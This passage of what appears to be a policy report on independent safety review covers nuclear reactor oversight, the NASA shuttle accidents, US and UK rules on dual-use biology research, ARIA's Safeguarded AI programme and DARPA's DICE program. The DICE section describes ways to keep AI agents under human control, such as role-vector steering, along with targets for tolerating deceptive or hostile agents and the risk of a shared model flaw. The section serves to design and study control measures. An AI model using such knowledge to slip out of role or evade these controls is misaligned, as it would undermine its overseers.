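The reform came too late to change the Fermi permit. Labor unions challenged the permit in court, and the Supreme Court sided with the AEC in 1961. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium, and part of the reactor's fuel melted. The accident injured nobody. It showed that the worry about melting fuel had been realistic, but it did not prove the committee right about the site, since the plant contained the damage.

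In 1974 Congress split up the AEC and moved the committee to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power without having to promote it.

### Narrowing the reactor committee's work

The 1957 law still protects the committee, but only in the duties Congress spelled out. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* quotes the basic duty, to advise on the hazards of reactors and "the adequacy of proposed safety standards". Over the decades, the NRC gave the committee more work. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to limit the committee to the minimum the law requires and focus its licensing reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" matters.

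The NRC published a rule on November 17, 2026, that reduces its reactor review committee's work to the minimum required by law. The rule will take effect on February 1, 2027, unless significant objections arrive by December 17, according to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026). The committee will no longer automatically review license renewals, of which the NRC expects 85. It will also need the commissioners' approval to start its own general safety reviews.

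Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says the change focuses experts "where it matters most". The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supports it, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). A new reactor design probably deserves more of an expert's time than a plant that engineers have monitored for forty years, although aging plants develop problems of their own. Democrats in Congress objected in July to a bill that would also limit the committee's reviews, according to Patteson's *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (2026).

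The direct savings on renewals are small. Gayed, who writes for investors and welcomes the rule, reports that the NRC estimates 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel for each one. His figures for another part of the rule imply about $220 an hour, so a renewal review costs roughly $42,000, which is very little for a license that lets a reactor run for another 20 years. The better argument for the rule is that it avoids delay, because Gayed says each extra round with the committee added months.

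The limit on reviews that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards can start on its own could matter more than the money. If the committee has to ask permission, it can still answer the NRC's questions, but it may never get to study a problem the NRC has overlooked. The committee has already begun to narrow its work. In a 2026 letter on proposed licensing rules, it said it had focused on the "unique, novel, and noteworthy aspects" of five topics.

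### Challenger: safety staff outside the room

In January 1967, a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule during a ground test. The following year, according to NASA, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside board, to advise the agency's administrator. The panel could look at anything, but its members worked part-time, and NASA's own safety staff did the daily checking.

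On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The evening before, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching because cold might stiffen the rubber. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

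The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, led by William Rogers, titled one chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". Nobody had invited a safety officer to the teleconference held the evening before the launch to discuss whether to proceed. At the Marshall center, which managed the boosters, the head of safety and quality reported to the director responsible for developing the hardware. The chief engineer's office at NASA headquarters had a staff of 20, of whom one spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another spent a tenth.

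More safety staff might have noticed in NASA's own records that O-ring damage was more common on cold flights. The commission counted damage on all four earlier flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. The discussion on the night before the launch concentrated on flights with damage and left out the undamaged warm flights, which hid the pattern.

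Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The commission recommended a headquarters safety office whose head would report directly to the administrator. NASA created one, but much of the safety staff at its centers still depended on the shuttle program for funding.

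### Columbia: safety staff in the room

In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had just stepped down as chair of the safety panel, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. He cited tight budgets and postponed improvements but did not predict a particular accident. On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch.

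After foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the area it hit while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had hit shuttles many times before without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a repair problem. Safety officers attended the managers' meetings, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were passive and did not give worried engineers another way to be heard.

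NASA had safety staff in its shuttle program, but they were not independent of it. The program paid for much of their work, and its manager was responsible for schedule and cost as well as safety. A safety officer who delayed a flight would create problems for the program that funded the job. This arrangement was dangerous even if everyone acted in good faith.

In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called for an independent technical authority. Its engineers would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only they could waive them. They would also analyze hazards and trends, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently check that a shuttle was ready to launch. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or program cost. The board had studied the US Navy's submarine programs, which also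 separate technical approval from the job of delivering a vessel on time.

Everyone on the safety panel resigned that September, after investigators and members of Congress criticized it as ineffective. Congress kept the panel but strengthened its reporting requirements. According to NASA, the panel must now report every year to Congress as well as the administrator, and examine the agency's safety management and culture. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2024* (2025) describes findings based on interviews, public meetings and "direct observations of NASA operations and decision-making".

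### Technical authority today

NASA now divides technical authority among engineering, safety and medical officials instead of keeping the single body that the Columbia board had proposed. These officials work outside the program manager's chain of command and can take a disagreement up to the administrator, who makes the final decision. This arrangement extends independent technical authority to every program instead of only the shuttle, but the officials are spread across NASA's centers and depend on the centers' leaders to support them.

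In its report for 2025, released in February 2026, the safety panel said that technical authority must be independent of cost and schedule pressure, apply the same standards to every program, and have enough resources and lasting support from leaders, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). The panel was worried about the resources. NASA's workforce was on course to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. Retirements can leave even independent officials without the expertise they need to catch faults.

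In 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule lost five thrusters as it approached the International Space Station with two astronauts aboard, and for a time it could not be controlled in at least one direction. NASA did not at first declare a mishap or even a "high-visibility close call". The panel found that this left NASA and Boeing staff confused about who could make decisions and who was responsible for the risk. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

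The Columbia board wanted independent engineers to decide what counted as an anomaly. More than twenty years later, the panel had to recommend that NASA make such declarations mandatory. It partly blamed the contract, under which NASA was buying Starliner flights as a fixed-price service while the capsule was still in development. SpaceQ quotes the panel's view that this "services contract" mentality sometimes conflicted with NASA's responsibility for managing risk.

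The panel has had more success with NASA's plans to return to the Moon. In its 2025 report, it concluded that Artemis III, then planned as a Moon landing, could not go ahead "with appropriate margins of safety" because it combined too many untried steps. Two days after the report came out, NASA announced major changes to the program, and Artemis III is now a docking test in Earth orbit. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, suggested that the timing was a coincidence, so the panel may have strengthened a decision he was already making.

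The landing has moved to Artemis IV, which carries many of the same risks. NASA plans to require only one uncrewed landing test, and the lander won't have to show that it can return to lunar orbit. In October 2026 the panel announced it would recommend another look at the mission, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). This recommendation will be a harder test of the panel's influence because Isaacman wants astronauts on the Moon before President Trump leaves office in January 2029.

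### What made reviewers effective

Most of these programs had plenty of the expertise that safety review requires. Thiokol's engineers understood the O-rings, and Los Alamos had some of the world's best physicists. Experts were most useful when they could work on a problem separately from the people who had already formed a view. This independence requires funding from outside the program, as the Columbia board recognized, because a reviewer's budget should not shrink after an unwelcome finding.

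Reviewers also need their own access to data. A member of NASA's safety panel said in October 2026 that a Moon landing would need 22 launches to fuel the lander. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is building one of the landers, replied that it would take six to eight. To explain the difference, a panel would need to inspect the company's calculations rather than rely on briefings. Funders should therefore secure access in the contract, before a company has any reason to withhold it.

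The power to stop work depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Before both shuttle accidents, managers expected engineers to prove that flying was dangerous. The engineers had worrying but incomplete evidence, so the flights continued. Under the Columbia board's proposal, a program that failed to meet a standard would need a waiver from independent engineers, and missing evidence would count against flying. This will sometimes delay a safe flight, which is a real drawback, but the flight can still take place later.

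Publishing safety warnings is a good check on slow decisions. Fermi-1 took years to build, so Congress and the people of Detroit would have had time to respond to the committee's warning if the AEC had released it. But managers settled Challenger's launch in a single evening, too quickly for a public report to help the crew. For decisions that fast, someone outside the program needs the authority to refuse immediately.

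## Review of research that could be misused

Safety boards for reactors and spacecraft try to prevent accidents, but some biology experiments can be dangerous even when they go exactly as planned, because their results tell other people how to cause harm. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to control mouse plagues added a gene to mousepox, a virus that doesn't make people ill. The altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, cites the fear that terrorists might use the same technique to make smallpox resistant to vaccines.

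Nobody can take back a method once it is published, so funders try to identify research that could be misused, known as dual-use research, before they pay for it. Researchers usually start by checking a list of dangerous agents or experiments to see whether their project needs review. If it does, their institution assesses the risks and benefits, and the funder decides whether to pay. A funded team must follow a plan that may change the experiment, tighten security or limit what the team publishes.

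Limits on publication are the hardest part to enforce. In 2011 two teams funded by the US government altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A federal advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details. The board changed its mind in March 2012, after the teams revised their papers, and the journals published both that year with their methods. If reviewers had examined the work as a proposal, they could have asked for a different experiment.

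### From a list to a definition

The US government issued its first policy on research that could be misused that same month. Agencies had to check any project that combined one of 15 listed agents and toxins with one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a germ more contagious. A second policy, in 2014, made universities responsible for identifying and assessing these projects. Scientists could easily tell whether the rules might apply to their work, since the list included Ebola, for example, but not mousepox.

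In the summer of 2014, government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That autumn, the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more harmful. The pause covered 21 projects, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). Such experiments are a small part of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger trait.

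The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced the pause in 2017 with a framework that used a definition instead of a list. It applied to any project "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen is likely to spread out of control and kill many people, and someone has made it more contagious or more virulent. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the department's main research funder, had to refer these projects to a group of experts from across the department.

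The group had eight criteria. Among other things, the benefits had to justify the risks, the laboratory had to have shown that it could work safely, and there could be no safer method that answered the question equally well. The germ also had to be a credible source of a future pandemic. That criterion kept scientists from creating exotic, dangerous germs out of curiosity, but it also meant the group could approve only work on germs that might really cause a pandemic.

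The review group could advise NIH but not overrule it, and NIH decided which projects the group saw. GAO found that HHS had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", so two officials could read the same proposal and reach different conclusions.

In the about seven years to July 2025, NIH referred only four projects to HHS for review. HHS found three acceptable after the researchers changed them or removed parts, and didn't fund the fourth. Two of the four were bird flu projects that had started in 2013, stopped during the pause and resumed after HHS reviewed them in 2018.

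Over a similar period, NIH supported 200 to 300 projects a year that involved the 15 listed agents. The gap between those figures doesn't prove that NIH missed anything, because a scientist can study a dangerous germ without making it more dangerous. But outsiders have little way to check. GAO found that HHS agencies reported the results of their misuse reviews to the White House and not to the public. In January 2026, GAO recommended that HHS publish more, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

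In May 2024, the White House combined the two systems into a new policy. It covered more experiments than the earlier rules but fewer than an earlier draft had proposed, according to *Science*'s *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticized the government's rules as too weak, gave the policy an A minus for being clearer. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of *The New York Times* that he was disappointed by how little the public would learn about the risky projects.

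### Executive Order 14292

Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June NIH announced that it would end support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest until a new policy was in place.

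The 120-day deadline passed in September 2025 without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The eventual policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects had stopped in the meantime, about half of them on tuberculosis.

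The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 rules. It has no list of germs. Instead, it names seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- helping it survive or spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
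- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Federal money can't pay for research that aims at one of these outcomes, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it, if the research could also seriously damage public health, farming, the economy, security or the environment. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that living things normally use.

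Research that only might produce one of the outcomes needs a review:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether a proposal could fall under the policy.
2. If it could, the scientist and a university committee of at least five people write a first analysis of its risks and benefits.
3. If the agency is interested in funding the project, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for preventing the banned outcomes.
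4. A single national review body studies the plan and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the work, the university committee checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan.

A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of banned research must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. Both the scientist and the university can lose their federal funding for biology for up to five years for failing to recognize and report such a result.

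The review body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work isn't covered. If it audited the full quarter, a false declaration would have a 25 percent chance of being audited, and a scientist who made four would have about a 68 percent chance of at least one audit. That would deter lying, but an auditor may still disagree with an honest scientist.

The new body is officially an "independent third-party" reviewer, but the agencies that fund the research set it up, and government officials sit on it. Its members can't have conflicts of interest, and it must report its recommendations to the public every year, which addresses part of GAO's complaint. It isn't clear whether an agency could fund a project against the body's advice. The body also lacks the legal protection that the nuclear reactor committee has had since 1957. Two bills introduced in Congress in March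 2025 would create an independent board with power to approve this research.

An agency can ask for a faster review in an emergency or for work critical to national security, but only if the potential benefits exceed the risks. This condition is odd because a large part of the review's purpose is to weigh the benefits against the risks.

In late 2026 the ban was in force, but the process for allowing borderline projects to resume wasn't ready. The review body was due by October 18. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their own instructions, until November 17, while another gives them 180 days, until January 16, 2027. In late November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes for its researchers, showed no NIH instructions. The projects that NIH had flagged earlier were still on hold.

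### Britain relies on researchers to speak up

Two British research councils and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, issued a joint statement on the misuse of research in 2005. UKRI now publishes its successor, the *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, which it updated in June 2026. The policy covers any biological or biomedical research that is meant to do good but could cause harm through misuse or an accidental release.

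UKRI gives examples of research that could be misused but doesn't treat them as a complete list. They include changing the range of animals a germ can infect, modeling how germs travel through the air, and searching wild animals for unknown microbes that might infect people and isolating them. They also include gene drives, which DARPA's Safe Genes program studied, and experiments that an AI system designs without human intervention.

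American rules have not restricted some of these activities. The 2017 framework exempted germs found in nature, and the 2026 policy doesn't ban purely computational work unless it involves a foreign institution or person of concern. But UKRI will consider research toward mirror life, which the US government refuses to fund.

Applicants to UKRI have to identify the risks of their own research and consider safer methods first. To study how a virus enters cells, for example, they might use a pseudovirus, which can get into a cell but can't multiply there. Reviewers comment on the risks as well as the science. UKRI can then seek more expert advice, require a formal risk assessment or make funding conditional on approval from a local safety committee. It can also reserve the right to check on the project later.

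UKRI promises that declaring a risk won't count against an applicant. An American scientist who declares one faces extra paperwork and up to three months of review, and at present the project may stop. The US penalizes hiding a risk much more heavily, but declaring one is also much more burdensome there. The British approach probably gets more honest answers from careful scientists, but does less about those who don't want to look for risks. UKRI's statement includes no figures on how many projects UKRI has changed or refused, so this guess is hard to test.

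### Insect Allies

A list of agents can miss a whole class of danger. DARPA's Insect Allies program aimed to change crops in the field with viruses carried by insects, but none of the 15 agents on the American misuse list caused plant disease. The program could have met the list's requirements without anyone asking how an enemy might use the technology.

In *Science* in 2018, the biologist Guy Reeves and his colleagues objected mainly to the insects. They asked why a protective virus would need aphids or whiteflies to deliver it when farmers can already spray their crops. Insects would be more useful to an attacker, who can't drive a sprayer through another country's fields. The critics also thought a weapon would be easier to make than the protective version, because damaging a plant takes less skill than improving one. Whether work is allowed under the Biological Weapons Convention depends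 largely on whether its purpose is peaceful, and other governments have to infer that purpose partly from the design.

Blake Bextine, the program's manager, replied that DARPA was making neither biological weapons nor the means to deliver them. He accepted that the technology could have more than one use, and said this was why universities led the work as open research, with regulators and ethicists involved. DARPA also argued that spraying would be impractical over large areas and might not reach the right parts of the plant. Its containment rules prohibited any open release and applied to both the laboratories and the greenhouses.

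DARPA's answer about spraying was the most useful part of its reply because it addressed whether the program needed its riskiest feature. An outside reviewer should have tested that answer before the program began, as UKRI's rule on safer alternatives would require. The promise of openness is harder to assess, because openness gives other countries less reason to suspect a secret weapon but also makes the method easier to copy.

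A similar program would probably need a review under the U.S. Government policy of 2026. The policy covers agents that harm plants, and its seven outcomes include helping an agent spread and changing what it infects. It also applies to DARPA, including research under the agency's flexible "other transactions".

### The DEFUSE proposal

In March 2018 EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, asked DARPA for about $14 million for a project named DEFUSE. Its partners included the University of North Carolina and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The team wanted to collect coronaviruses from bats in southern China, work out which might infect people, and vaccinate the bats in their caves. It planned to test the viruses by attaching their spike proteins, which let a virus enter cells, to other bat viruses and trying to infect human cells and mice carrying a human gene.

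DARPA rejected the proposal. According to a leaked summary of its review, the work might count as gain-of-function or dual-use research, but the team had not mentioned or assessed those risks. This omission may not have been the deciding factor, because the summary also listed scientific weaknesses, including doubts that the vaccines would protect against such varied viruses. DARPA seems to have thought a contract could fix the omission, since the reviewer suggested that any contract to fund the work should include a plan for reducing the risk of misuse and communicating the results responsibly.

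The proposal is well authenticated. DRASTIC, a group of amateur and professional researchers looking into the origin of COVID-19, published it in September 2021 after receiving it from an anonymous source. DARPA wouldn't confirm it at the time, citing rules on unsuccessful bids. But the US Geological Survey, which had a scientist on the planned project, later released drafts of it and related emails under the Freedom of Information Act. Peter Daszak, who led EcoHealth, also answered questions about it in Congress in 2024. The summary of DARPA's review depends more on the original leak, so its exact wording is less certain.

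Many people have read DEFUSE as a clue to the origin of COVID-19, partly because the team considered adding to spike proteins a feature that the pandemic virus also has. The proposal shows what the scientists wanted to do in 2018, but there is no public proof that anyone did it. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from this kind of research, although one of the eight experts GAO interviewed was convinced that COVID-19 had.

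The government's formal rules for misuse review would have been little help. The SARS virus and its relatives in bats weren't among the 15 listed agents, and the HHS framework, then a few months old, covered only research that HHS funded. If the leaked summary is accurate, DARPA's reviewer noticed the problem anyway, but a reviewer who knew less virology or was more enthusiastic about the project might have missed it.

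### Lists or judgment

A scientist can check a list in a minute, and an inspector can use it to prove that a laboratory broke the rule. Lists can also be precise. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may hold the most dangerous germs and toxins, listed one strain of mpox with a death rate of about 10 percent and left out the milder strain that caused the 2022 outbreak.

Adding a germ to the select agent list can do harm. When SARS-CoV-2 appeared, HHS officials kept it off the list because hospitals and testing laboratories would have had to meet the program's reporting and inspection rules in the middle of a pandemic. By law, HHS could waive those rules for at most 60 days. In November 2021 it instead listed any hybrid made by adding virulence genes from the original SARS virus to SARS-CoV-2. This was a sensible compromise, but it was possible only because HHS already knew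 which experiment it was worried about.

A broad definition can cover an experiment that nobody has thought of yet, but everyone has to interpret it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch's view that the 2026 policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government means to discourage all research on infectious disease.

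The tuberculosis projects show why scientists worry. A researcher who grows the bacteria with a new antibiotic to learn how resistance develops could produce resistant bacteria, one of the seven outcomes. People can disagree about whether that "could" seriously damage society. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so a new pandemic seems unlikely, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise against applying.

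The number of projects affected also seems to depend heavily on how the policy defines risky research. NIH sent four projects for special review in about seven years under the 2017 definition, and 40 stopped in 2025 under the broader one. Either the old system overlooked a lot of risky work or the new one stops a lot of fairly safe work, and probably both are partly true. The benefits of the riskier gain-of-function work are just as uncertain. Seven of GAO's eight experts said it had taught scientists something about germs, but they split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments.

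A funder can combine methods. It could keep a short list of experiments that always need outside review and ask all other applicants a general question about misuse. A specialist could answer questions about doubtful cases within days, and the funder could publish the answers without the sensitive details. Scientists would then learn what the definition means from these cases, much as people learn what a vague law means from court decisions.

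### Work without public money

Grant conditions don't bind researchers who don't want a grant. Under the 2026 policy, a university that receives federal money for biology must look for risky work funded by other sponsors and report it every year. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them could hurt its chances of federal funding later. The government acknowledges in the policy that it would need new legislation to stop all of the banned research.

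The select agent rules bind private laboratories, as do British laws on dangerous germs and genetically modified organisms. Legislators have generally used lists or fairly specific duties in these laws, probably in part because people must be able to tell what a law with criminal penalties forbids. Private laboratories are therefore subject to the kind of rule most likely to miss a new hazard, while the broader tests apply mainly to publicly funded scientists.

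One way around this is to control a supply that nearly every laboratory needs. In November 2026 the White House issued a policy on synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialist companies or print on their own machines. Scientists who receive federal funding for biology will have to buy from suppliers that check customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, for dangerous sequences. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

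But the duty to use a supplier that screens orders still applies only to recipients of federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rule to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would partly achieve this. Large American DNA companies support a law for the whole market because they already screen orders and compete with firms that don't.

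Public research can also help private laboratories do things that public rules would forbid. In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) ask what happens if a private scientist takes an AI model or data from the government's Genesis Mission and does the laboratory work independently. A grant condition wouldn't cover that experiment, but the government could set terms for access to the model.

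## Safety terms and targets in awards for autonomous AI

Grant conditions bind only recipients, but a funder can require a great deal of them. ARIA restricted the kind of organization that could receive an £18 million award for advanced AI. DARPA lets both companies and universities apply to its program on large groups of autonomous AI agents, but requires their systems to meet targets that include staying under control.

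### ARIA's conditions on the recipient

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has run since mid-2024. Its original plan was to keep frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, inside a secure facility and use it to build narrower AI tools for jobs such as running critical infrastructure. Each tool would leave the facility with a mathematical guarantee that it was safe in the setting where people would use it.

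In *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals published that June, ARIA offered £18 million to a single organization to do the programme's machine-learning work. ARIA required the recipient to be as good at governing itself as at research, because it expected success to matter worldwide and thought poor security or risk management could harm people outside the project. Applicants could write up to 10 pages on the technical questions and up to 40 on questions about the organization.

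The recipient had to be a nonprofit based in Britain. Companies couldn't receive the money, and universities couldn't host the work directly, because ARIA didn't expect either to meet its standards for governance and security. It didn't explain further, but the likely problem with companies is that their investors want a return, which gives directors a reason to release products early. The likely problem with universities is that their laboratories depend on open publication and a steady flow of students and visitors, which makes it hard to keep work secret.

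Both could still take part by creating a separate nonprofit. A leading AI company could fund the nonprofit, license technology to it and let it use the company's name, provided that the two had separate boards and legal structures. This was a sensible compromise, since such companies employ many of the people ARIA wanted, but it left the separate board as the main protection against the parent company's influence.

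ARIA wanted a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served "humanity and society at large". Unlike ARIA's own ethics advisers, this board would have had real power over the work. The mission is broad enough to justify almost any decision, so the board's choices would have depended heavily on who its directors were. ARIA asked applicants how they would choose and replace directors, and what incentives the directors would face.

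It also asked how applicants would make nonprofit status as permanent as the law allows, and how they would stop inventions from leaving the nonprofit through a restructuring, spin-off company or exclusive license. The worry was realistic, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later moved most of its work into a business with outside investors.

ARIA meant the security condition to prevent leaks of algorithmic ideas and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who copied the weights could run the system without its safeguards. ARIA accepted that secrecy would limit how much the organization could publish. It set no fixed rule on intellectual property and asked applicants to explain what they would patent, keep secret or release.

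Finally, applicants needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, which could be conditional on ARIA's award. The money would pay for non-research running costs and add to the research budget. ARIA also wanted the organization to become independent of ARIA and survive after the programme ended in 2027. But if applicants secured only the minimum, ARIA would have supplied five-sixths of the budget, and outside donors might have made their own demands. An AI company that founded the nonprofit could have been its main donor.

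Conditions like these can influence decisions that no project plan mentions, but they are hard to enforce after the award. ARIA planned "light touch" quarterly reports on progress and costs, and the milestones it described were technical. ARIA could also have made later payments depend on an outside check of the board's independence and the organization's security.

### Why ARIA dropped the award

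Applications closed on October 1, 2025, and ARIA expected the work to start in early 2026. Instead, it moved the £18 million to another part of the programme. Programme director Nora Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026. Ammann writes that frontier AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected when it wrote the original thesis in early 2024, and that countries seemed less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its work against safety guarantees.

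ARIA moved the money because AI models were improving so quickly. It had set aside the £18 million for fine-tuning, which gives an existing model extra training for a particular job. That training isn't worth much if ordinary models can soon do the job without it. ARIA had seen this possibility in 2025, when it asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed and to allow for general progress in their forecasts. Ammann mentions a newer example, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated two to 17 weeks.

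Neither reason concerns the conditions on the recipient, so we can't tell from this case whether an organization could have met them. But the case does show that such conditions take time. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams just to prepare full proposals, and by then the technical plan was out of date. The winner would still have had to set up a new institution and hire staff for a two-year project.

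The money now supports open-source tools for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Suppose that x measures how far a power grid has strayed from its target, and that a controller corrects it every second so that

next x = 0.9x + w

where w is a random disturbance of at most 1 in either direction. If x starts between −10 and 10, it can never leave that range, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. An AI system might need a long search to find a good controller, but anyone can check this proof in a line. That is the attraction of the method, since people don't have to trust the AI that did the work.

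They do have to trust the description of the grid. If real disturbances reach 1.5, x can drift almost to 15, even though the proof is correct. Ammann similarly says that as AI does more of the proving, the specifications and assumptions become the main things people have to get right. The programme therefore funds ways for people to inspect them, and research on who should decide how much risk is acceptable and how institutions using the tools can remain accountable.

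As of May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some left for applications, starting with cybersecurity. Organizations will be able to download the open-source software without having a mission-bound board, so ARIA has given up most of the control it wanted in 2025. This is reasonable for a proof checker, which is far less dangerous than a frontier AI system, but it also means ARIA has turned some of its governance demands into research topics.

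### DICE: staying under control as a target

DARPA published the call for proposals *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* on June 10, 2026. Most groups of AI agents today have a central planner that assigns tasks. DARPA considers this too slow for a battle and too easy to disable. It wants up to 100,000 agents to organize themselves and carry out long missions "without a human explicitly directing every action while remaining under human control".

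*Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2026) is more specific about the human role. A person assigns the mission, and the agents then work without continuous human intervention.

Each agent will have an "adaptor", software that handles cooperation with other agents and keeps the agent in its role. DARPA suggests auctions as one way for agents to cooperate. An agent notified of a mission can pass it on, offer to do part of it and announce the rest, or take on all of it. If an agent fails, the others bid for its task, so the group doesn't need a whole new plan.

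To keep an agent in its role, the adaptor might change the model's internal activity. Engineers would ask the model the same question with and without an assigned role and record its activity each time. The difference is a "role vector", and the adaptor can add more of it when the agent drifts:

adjusted activity = current activity + k × (activity with role − activity without role)

The number k sets how strongly the adaptor intervenes. This approach works only if engineers can see the model's internals. With a closed commercial model, the adaptor would have to rely on methods such as editing the agent's memory, restricting its tools or giving it incentives to behave well.

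Susmit Jha, the program's manager, set out provisional targets for the program's three phases when he presented it to possible applicants. They appear in Jha (2026), *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*:

| Target | Phase 1 (9 months) | Phase 2 (15 months) | Phase 3 (12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages between agents in a mission | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
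| Share of agents that fail or turn hostile | 20%, ordinary failures | 20%, including deceptive agents | 33% |
| Messages needed to recover, for N agents | about N² | about N log N | about N |
| Steps for which an agent keeps to its role | 1,000 | 1,000 under attack | 10,000 under attack |

The 33 percent target is very demanding. Computer scientists call a member of a group "Byzantine" if it may do anything, including lying and conspiring with others. Around 1980, they proved that a group without unforgeable signatures can be sure of reaching agreement only if it has at least 3f + 1 members, where f is the number of Byzantine members. A group of 100,000 can therefore tolerate at most 33,333 Byzantine members, or just over 33 percent.

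That limit applies whatever makes the agents misbehave, but if 40 percent of them used the same model, one flaw in it could make many fail together and take the group past the limit. DARPA wants a mixture of models, which should help. But Jha cites research suggesting that AI models represent the world in more similar ways as they improve. He hopes this will let one method of control work on many models, but it could also make them vulnerable to the same attack.

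Some of the early targets are loose. With 500 agents, N² is 250,000 messages, or 50 times as many as in the whole Phase 1 mission. The notation ignores constant multipliers, so the real figure could be much lower, but a team could easily meet a target stated this way. DARPA expects the team that runs the tests to replace these general targets with more specific ones.

### How DARPA will test the agents

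All testing will be in simulation, and DARPA won't pay for robots or physical trials. In month 8, the self-organizing groups will compete against a group with a central planner. From Phase 2 on, the funded teams will compete against each other, and DARPA will use a playoff in month 23 to decide which of them continue. The budget assumes a February 2027 start, which would put the playoff around December 2028.

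A separate team will build the simulator, supply the agents and run the contests. Its members can't also work for a competing team, even as subcontractors. The testers will withhold the final scenarios for the last contest from the competing teams, so nobody can tune a system to them in advance. These are good rules, and they give DICE more independent measurement than URSA had when it relied on advisers.

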